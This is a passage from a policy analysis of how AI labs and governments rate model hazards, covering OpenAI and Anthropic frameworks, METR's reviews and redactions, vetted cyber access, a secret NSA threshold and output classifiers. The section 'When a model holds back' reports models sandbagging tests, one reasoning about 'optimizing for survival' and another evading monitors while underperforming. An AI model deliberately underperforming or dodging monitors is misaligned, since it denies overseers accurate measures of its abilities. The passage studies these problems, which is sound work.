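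OpenAI was more flexible about what the labels required. In February it interpreted a safeguard as including a condition about autonomy, and in August it interpreted a halt as allowing continued work. Both interpretations reduced the burden of a high rating. Careless drafting could explain them, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the effect on incentives is the same either way. In the cost model, a designator chooses too low a label to avoid the burden of a higher one. A company that can reduce that burden after assigning the label has less reason to assign the wrong one, but its accurate labels provide less protection.

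### When a model holds back

All these ratings depend on tests, and a model can make its abilities look weaker by "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and found that it sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Sandbagging can lower a rating much as a designator who wants a low one would, even if everyone at the lab wants an accurate rating.

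OpenAI guards against a simpler version of the problem by counting refusals as correct answers when it compares a model's biology results with a threshold, so that refusals don't make the model look less knowledgeable than it is. This doesn't help if a model deliberately gives a wrong answer. Irregular had a different problem when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, which gave up on some hacking challenges or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to make it continue.

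Astra made the problem more serious because, when testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught. This casts little doubt on Astra's own rating, since hiding ability, or sandbagging, lowers a model's score, and Astra scored high enough for the top level. It matters more for a future model that scores just under a threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI is then supposed to find a test that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability, but both remedies require someone to suspect that the low score is false.

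## What did outside reviewers find in Anthropic's ratings, and what could they publish?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) as a precaution on 22 May 2025, nine months before OpenAI gave a coding model its High cyber rating, also as a precaution. ASL-3 combined tighter security for the model's weights with filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had the ability. In one small trial, people using Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a bioweapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

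To rule a level out or prove that a model has reached it, a lab needs evidence that makes the conclusion almost certain. If the lab's experts put the chance that a model qualifies at 30 percent, the lab can do neither. But if failing to label a model that qualifies does nine times as much harm as labeling one that doesn't, the lab should apply the label whenever that chance is above 10 percent, so a lab that waits for proof will apply it too late.

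The decision goes against the prediction that burdensome labels tend to get lower over time, though Anthropic had kept this burden modest. It expected the filters to cause refusals on only a narrow set of topics. The week before the decision, it had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights.

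### What version 3 changed

In February 2026, with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause if protections were not ready. It argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones might set the pace of AI development. It also said that tests were too crude to show clearly which side of a threshold a model was on, and that the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable governments, might be impossible for any company acting alone.

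Critics objected that Anthropic was abandoning the promise just as keeping it might start to hurt the company. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, found the change understandable but worried that danger could now build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Dropping the promise to pause removed one reason to rate models too low, since a lab that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a strong interest in finding that it hasn't. But the new policy also depends more on Anthropic's own argument about each risk, which it sets out in its Risk Reports. Outsiders can check, at least in part, whether those arguments are sound, and METR has done so several times.

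### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The threshold that has caused the most trouble concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build a better successor, capabilities could improve faster than anyone can assess them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the current version of the threshold. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles from its baseline rate.

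The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

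Doubling each researcher's output doesn't count. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that an experiment may now take an afternoon to set up but still have to wait for a training run. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and nobody thinks the models themselves are improving 12 times faster.

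The baseline is the hardest part to estimate because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Two people with the same data can therefore reach different answers.

### The right answer on poor evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report dealt with an earlier version of this threshold, which also covered automating research in other important fields. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its staff used the model.

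METR published its review in May. It agreed with the conclusion but thought it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More seriously, the argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

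METR accepted the low rating because better evidence had become available since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated such a field. The rating was probably correct, but Anthropic had not shown this. The miscounted answer favoured the lower rating, but one mistake is not evidence that the miscount was deliberate.

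METR's complaint about acceleration soon proved important. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic still found that its models had not met the threshold, but with less confidence than before, partly because models were reaching the top scores on its tests. It said AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

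Anthropic was less reassuring in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was a factor just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the public version understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

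The public wording, that the factor is less than two, was true of a central estimate of 1.97 but described it poorly, because a reader could as easily imagine 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The case resembles the car ratings that bunched just inside a favourable boundary, except that Anthropic doesn't seem to have changed the number, but left out how close it was to two.

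### METR's measure and Anthropic's measure

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before comes from a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review. METR compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. The estimate does not use the policy's definition of a doubling.

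The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

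Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger in METR's comparison. To guard against this, the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended period of progress without significant help from AI, which could show a smaller speed-up.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, with other causes accounting for the rest. If that guess is right and progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, then without AI it would be running at about 1.18 times the old rate. Actual progress would be about 1.6 times that, which is short of a doubling. This calculation is rough, since it uses uncertain numbers and assumes that the causes simply add together. Still, it shows that METR's "about twice" can be right even if the policy's factor of two has not been met.

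The policy could also be easier to satisfy than METR's measure, because Anthropic may count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but credited the assessment to colleagues, compared it with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this view and finds the result unsurprising. Mowshowitz also notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, but an outsider without METR's access could not have included them.

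### Met on expectation

Anthropic changed its designation on 10 November, in an amendment to the filing for its planned public share offering. It wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the later statement, which was about the company's rate of progress rather than a single model. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its researchers. METR (2026) had tested an early version and also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

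Zinner compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version it reported the new determination and removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. As of 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

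Counting expected progress makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show that research has sped up, the research that produced the tested models is already over. A company that waits for the scores will always label late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. The filing does not identify the future models, the amount of acceleration or when Anthropic expects it, and forecasts for future models were among the evidence that METR could not publish.

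A company determined to avoid the label would hardly have announced it on this basis. But Anthropic also had incentives to apply it. A company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it hides a known risk, and investors may also like to hear that its models speed up its research. Applying the label had also become less burdensome. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, do more ambitious security research, and check systematically for misalignment, none of which requires it to stop development.

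One of Anthropic's planned measures was to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reached that goal for its biological weapons filters on 6 October, five weeks before the determination.

It is unclear whether the new designation requires an outside review. Anthropic must obtain one for a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold, but the 10 November determination names no model. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

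On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is a real commercial sacrifice, but it addresses this hazard only indirectly, because Anthropic's staff can use the models to accelerate its research without a general release.

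### What METR saw and what it could print

METR could find the problem with the August wording because it had read the private report. How much it could see, and how much of that it could write about, has varied a good deal between reviews.

Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR warned at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. It had similar access for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* then examined four companies at once, under terms described in a thread reposted as Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In October, three METR researchers assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment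 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| METR's review | What METR saw | Who controlled the text, and what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, March 2026 | Unredacted report and other material | Anthropic redacted its own report; METR discussed the redactions in its review |
| Automated research, May 2026 | The report and some non-public evidence | Anthropic withheld underlying evidence; METR did not judge whether it should have |
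| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the August report only | Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything; it redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its comments |
| Acceleration, November 2026 | Private August report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
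| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | The model, plus some information from Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |

Anthropic had the most formal power over the October review but cut nothing from it. It cut a great deal in November, when METR had learned far more. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of openness, since a company has nothing to remove if the reviewer has seen nothing sensitive.

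METR's access in November was unusually deep. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

METR also had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. This is useful because it lets readers of the November assessment see roughly where the gaps are, whereas readers of the public August report could not tell that the private one contained a more worrying estimate. Readers still cannot judge the missing evidence themselves, and METR acknowledged that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be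 ideal".

METR also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data, but outside experts don't have access to it.

### Safety or commercial advantage?

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The safety argument for this is serious. METR had seen detailed measures of how Anthropic trains its models and divides its computing power. If the danger is that AI research speeds up beyond anyone's control, an account of how one lab sped up is dual use, because it would help outsiders judge the risk and also help other labs, including any with weaker safeguards, go faster. Anthropic could not take the information back after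 publishing it.

The same information would also help competitors win Anthropic's customers. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to move faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

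A reader can't tell whether Anthropic removed pages for safety or commercial reasons, because the other developers who might spread the hazard are also its competitors. Either motive would lead Anthropic to remove a page that would teach them something useful. The motives would lead to different cuts only where material is dangerous but worthless to a competitor, or harmless but valuable to one. A reader would have to see the missing pages to know whether Anthropic removed any harmless material that was valuable to competitors.

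The safety argument for withholding seems weaker for some of the material. A forecast of a future model's scores would tell a competitor how good the model might be, but not how to build it, so there is less safety reason to withhold it than a training method. Still, a lab that learned it was falling behind might cut corners to catch up. The admission in the private August report that progress might already have doubled contains no method either. Outsiders could read it by November, which suggests that Anthropic had no pressing safety reason to withhold it in August.

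A third possibility is that a company redacts to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic's record is some evidence against this, since the company has published a good deal that reflects badly on itself. Its August report revealed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of AI labs, was grateful for alarming information that the company did not have to disclose, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers are also better placed than the widows in *Reynolds*, because METR, unlike the judges in that case, had read the evidence that stayed secret.

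California's SB 53 does not separate commercial from safety motives either. When a large developer publishes documents required by the law, it may make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. Protecting trade secrets is a sufficient reason on its own, so a developer with a purely commercial motive need not claim a safety one. The developer must describe each redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

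Those duties apply to documents published under the law. Anthropic handles SB 53 through a separate compliance framework, and METR published its assessment itself, so the duties may not cover the redactions that mattered most in November. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but also wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

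## Does limiting access reward a lab for calling its model dangerous?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities, and let only selected organisations use it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some observers dismissed this as a publicity stunt. If they were right, a high hazard level can make a model more valuable to its owner, so labs have a reason to overstate their models' hazards as well as understate them.

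In the cost model, even a small reward could have this effect. In the earlier example, a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 9. A reward of only 0.9 units per hazardous label cancels most of the cost of a false alarm, which makes a miss 99 times as costly as a false alarm. The designator would then label 62 percent of all items hazardous instead of 23 percent. But a lab gets the rewards and the burdens together, so its incentive depends on the difference between them.

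### How a customer gets in

OpenAI began vetting users for cybersecurity work in February 2026 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The programme relied on automated identity checks at first and later added further levels, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. It is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. OpenAI introduced the two current access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

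Individuals, companies and governments can apply. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, of the kind banks use. A company applies through an administrator, and OpenAI may ask about its security expertise and planned work. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours a large security firm over a lone researcher.

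| Access | Who can apply (late November 2026) | What it unlocks | Advanced hacking requests completed (August test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with the usual safeguards | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on several general models | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Fewer refusals on more models, and specialised cyber models | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

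The test in the last column used requests such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login, and Blue made almost no difference to those. Blue is meant for more routine defence, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, where OpenAI's filters had been blocking legitimate work. OpenAI had planned to give Blue users Astra's advanced cyber functions, but in late November they still got Astra with its standard safeguards unless their organisation also had Red approval.

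A rejected applicant has little recourse. Some can retry the identity check, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complained of being rejected after passing the identity check. Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted the same person at once. One complaint doesn't show how common such rejections are, but OpenAI has admitted that it removed some people's Blue access because of an error in its verification process. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting it back. Under its contract for companies, OpenAI can end a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

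Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives Mythos to defenders who look for flaws in their own systems, and it widened the group on 2 June. RUSI reports complaints from security researchers that they don't understand what kind of access labs have given them. OpenAI takes a similar approach with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research that it offers to vetted organisations.

### How a high rating could pay

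A lab that calls its model too dangerous for the public also tells investors and customers that the model is powerful. When Sam Altman announced OpenAI's first High-rated cyber model in February, he left out the company's doubts about the rating.

People have suspected labs of calling their models dangerous to create hype since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. It began with smaller versions and released the largest that November, to give people time to assess the models and their effects on society. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, thought it "very clear" that a mature version of the technology could produce disinformation. RUSI thinks that hype and sincere concern have long existed side by side in the labs. GPT-2 fits that view, because Clark was more worried about later systems than about the one OpenAI was holding back.

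Limited access can also give a lab bargaining power over its customers. OpenAI forbids companies in its cyber programme to sell or share their access without its written consent. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a partner programme that lets approved firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. The ban on resale helps keep those capabilities away from attackers, but it also means a security company needs a deal with OpenAI before it can offer them to its customers.

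Governments may also reward a lab. RUSI argues that giving the US government early access may help a lab win government contracts, and that being a trusted partner has commercial value of its own.

Finally, alarming ratings could lead to rules that hurt competitors. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't check users' identities or cut them off. A law requiring such controls for dangerous models would burden open-weight developers far more than it would OpenAI or Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big US labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their lead. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, since OpenAI was already issuing similar warnings in 2019, before it had such competitors.

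### What a high rating costs

A lab that restricts a model gives up sales to everyone it turns away. How much it loses depends on whether those customers will accept a weaker model instead, and whether the lab had enough computing power to serve them. Customers who get access may still be dissatisfied. Many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). RUSI expects restrictions to push customers outside the United States towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones, so restricting access may help the rivals that the labs are supposedly trying to hurt.

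Talk of danger can also attract unwelcome government attention. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the Mythos announcement started the process that led to a presidential order on advanced AI in June. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Mythos and a related model, Fable 5, off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". The government cleared a broad launch about 12 days later.

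Companies seem to have anticipated this drawback. A lab might still like the prestige of a dangerous model, but it evidently doesn't like waiting to sell one. A draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got it, and some in the industry pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm. The final order allows up to 30 days.

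Hype also can't explain results that outsiders can check. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They had reason to defend their own design, so their withdrawal is better evidence of the model's ability than Anthropic's own claims.

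The attack doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos, or why it did. It was also excellent publicity, because true claims about a model can help sell it at least as well as false ones.

### Telling caution from marketing

A lab worried that its model is dangerous and a lab looking for publicity would both announce a powerful model and limit access to it. To tell them apart, we need cases in which the two motives would lead to different choices.

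OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber only to Red customers but rated it High, the same level as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released broadly. OpenAI could therefore make a product scarce without giving it a higher rating. Rating it Critical would have been the obvious way to make the new model seem special, but OpenAI decided that the evidence didn't support that. This counts against the idea that labs inflate formal levels to sell access, though it is only one case and is weak evidence about how labs advertise.

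The choice of customers would be a better test. A cautious lab would admit those who can do the most good with the least risk, while a lab using scarcity to make money would favour those who spend the most. OpenAI warns that buying its products doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to operators of critical infrastructure, nonprofits and people who maintain open-source software. Both policies are consistent with caution. Figures on whom OpenAI approves and rejects, and how much each applicant spends, would be far more informative, but none seem to be public.

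The timing of a wider release could also help show why a lab limited access. Anthropic launched Fable 5, which RUSI describes as a "Mythos-class" model for general use, on 9 June, about two months after it announced Mythos. Defenders may have used those months to fix flaws while Anthropic built better safeguards, or the limited release may have already generated enough publicity. If a lab published its conditions for a wider release in advance, outsiders could check whether it waited until they were met.

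Internal messages would be the most direct evidence, but even a full search of them might not settle the matter, since a full search at the credit-rating agencies turned up very little. The desire for publicity may well affect how strongly labs emphasize danger, but no public evidence shows that a lab has raised a formal hazard level to get publicity.

### The government's secret threshold

A government that assigns hazard levels has its own interests. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted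 partners get it, and help choose those partners.

The NSA has two reasons to over-designate models as dangerous. It spies on foreign computers as well as protecting government ones, so early access to a powerful hacking model is useful to it. Like the officials who classify documents, it would also face more blame for missing a dangerous model than for labelling a safe one dangerous. But the White House wants American companies to release models quickly, which is a reason to designate few. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian AI testing body, should lead evaluations. That would at least separate designation from an agency that benefits from using the models.

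The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. It argues that the export controls and the delay to GPT-5.6 turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system that no law authorises. A president could hold back one company's model while letting a friendlier competitor release its own. The centre has no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But outsiders would have trouble detecting favouritism if it did happen.

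They can read the order, so they know who decides, how long the government can keep a model to itself, and that the order doesn't authorise mandatory licences. But they can't see the tests or the threshold, so they can't work out whether the NSA has classified a model correctly or treated two similar models alike. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer that disagrees can't sue under the order, because it creates no enforceable rights.

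Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry it most. But those reasons don't justify withholding the number of covered models or a general description of which models are covered. RUSI contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models but sets out their powers in published articles.

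The government finished the voluntary framework by 1 August and went over it with selected companies on 4 August. The order had not classified the framework, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said the lack of classification didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The public knows the framework's contents only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. That sounds broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. During the 30-day review, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.

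The framework also leaves out open models. If the labs hoped that warnings about danger would lead to rules on their open-weight rivals, they got the opposite result, since only closed models face the review.

Still, the secrecy may help the largest labs in another way. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big labs can plan around rules that smaller and open-source developers have never seen. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefing also have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing its terms. This may not matter much yet, because many of these companies have models too weak to qualify.

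On 29 September six large AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord did not clarify whom the June order covers. Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished and that nobody outside knew which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent criticism.

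### A published scale for biological tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has publicly proposed four hazard levels for AI tools trained on biological data (Carter and Butchello, 2026, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*). A tool's level determines who may use it. The rules are looser if the developer keeps the tool on its own servers and offers access through an application programming interface (API), because the developer can then watch for misuse and keep its safeguards in place.

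| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model trained on many kinds of protein or genome sequences, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
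| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A user would count as identifiable and legitimate after confirming an email address or phone number and showing a link to a relevant institution or group. A user showing a reason for access would also confirm their identity, perhaps in a video call, and give some sign of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications. Proving a specific project would require documents such as a grant, or confirmation from someone else at the institution.

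Checks like these favour people at rich, established universities. Several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria so that researchers at newer or poorer institutions, especially in the Global South, would not be disadvantaged. API access also helps these researchers, since it spares them the cost of running a model themselves. Under the proposal, platforms that host these tools should also apply transparent and consistent criteria, which would give rejected applicants better grounds to contest a decision than OpenAI's support staff can offer.

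Developers would assign the levels themselves, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. Many have no such help, so the framework lists ways each type of tool could cause harm. It adds three factors that may justify a higher level: training or validation on new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything documented, and usefulness across many organisms. The framework has no numerical cutoffs and is based on interviews and a workshop, so nobody knows whether two developers would give the same tool the same level. But because the criteria are public, an outsider can apply them to a released tool and challenge the level the developer chose, which isn't possible with the NSA's threshold.

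A developer who rates a tool level 1 can simply publish it, while one who chooses level 4 has to check people's projects, which takes staff and money. The cost model therefore predicts that developers will rate their tools too low. Carter and Butchello would make honest ratings less burdensome by relaxing the user checks for tools behind an API and by having funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly.

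One of their risk factors could make matters worse, though. A tool may deserve a higher level once its developer has shown in the laboratory that its designs work. A developer who wants a low rating can skip the experiment, and then nobody finds out how dangerous the tool is.

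## Which way do hazardous-output categories err?

Anthropic sells a model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and gives selected partners the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. What an ordinary customer can do with the model therefore depends on how software labels each request. These labels are easier to study than model ratings, because researchers can put hundreds of test questions to dozens of models and count errors in both directions.

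### Four categories and a safety margin

Classifiers scan each Fable 5 conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A weaker Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic trained the cybersecurity classifiers to recognise four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, data theft | Block |
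| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to check its defences), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
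| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

Even the top two categories include legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, and that high-risk tasks are part of a security professional's ordinary job. An authorised penetration test differs from a real attack in who carries it out and who gave permission. A classifier usually can't verify either, so Anthropic blocks both the test and the attack.

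A request to find a certain kind of flaw is high-risk if only Fable 5 can find it, and becomes low-risk once other companies' widely available models can find it too. This is sensible, because an attacker gains little from Fable 5 if another tool does the same job. But it gives Anthropic some discretion, since someone has to choose the models for comparison and decide how reliably they find the flaw.

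Anthropic also blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it calls this a "safety margin" and says a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

In the model, widening the margin lowers the cutoff. With d = 2, moving the cutoff from 1.0 to 0.5 reduces misses from 16 to 7 percent and raises false alarms from 16 to 31 percent. At a cutoff of 0, misses fall to 2 percent and false alarms reach 50 percent. If one request in ten is hazardous, a cutoff of 0.5 makes sense for someone who thinks a miss does about 24 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a cutoff of 0 makes sense for someone who thinks it does about 67 times as much. Anthropic hasn't said what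 ratio it had in mind.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to accept false alarms. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the general release by weeks or months. Over-designating outputs can thus get a model to market sooner, just as under-designating the model can. The safety reason was serious too, since Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help in biology. But the compromise mostly burdened biologists, while programmers benefited from the earlier release.

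On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85 percent. Fable 5 now answers more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

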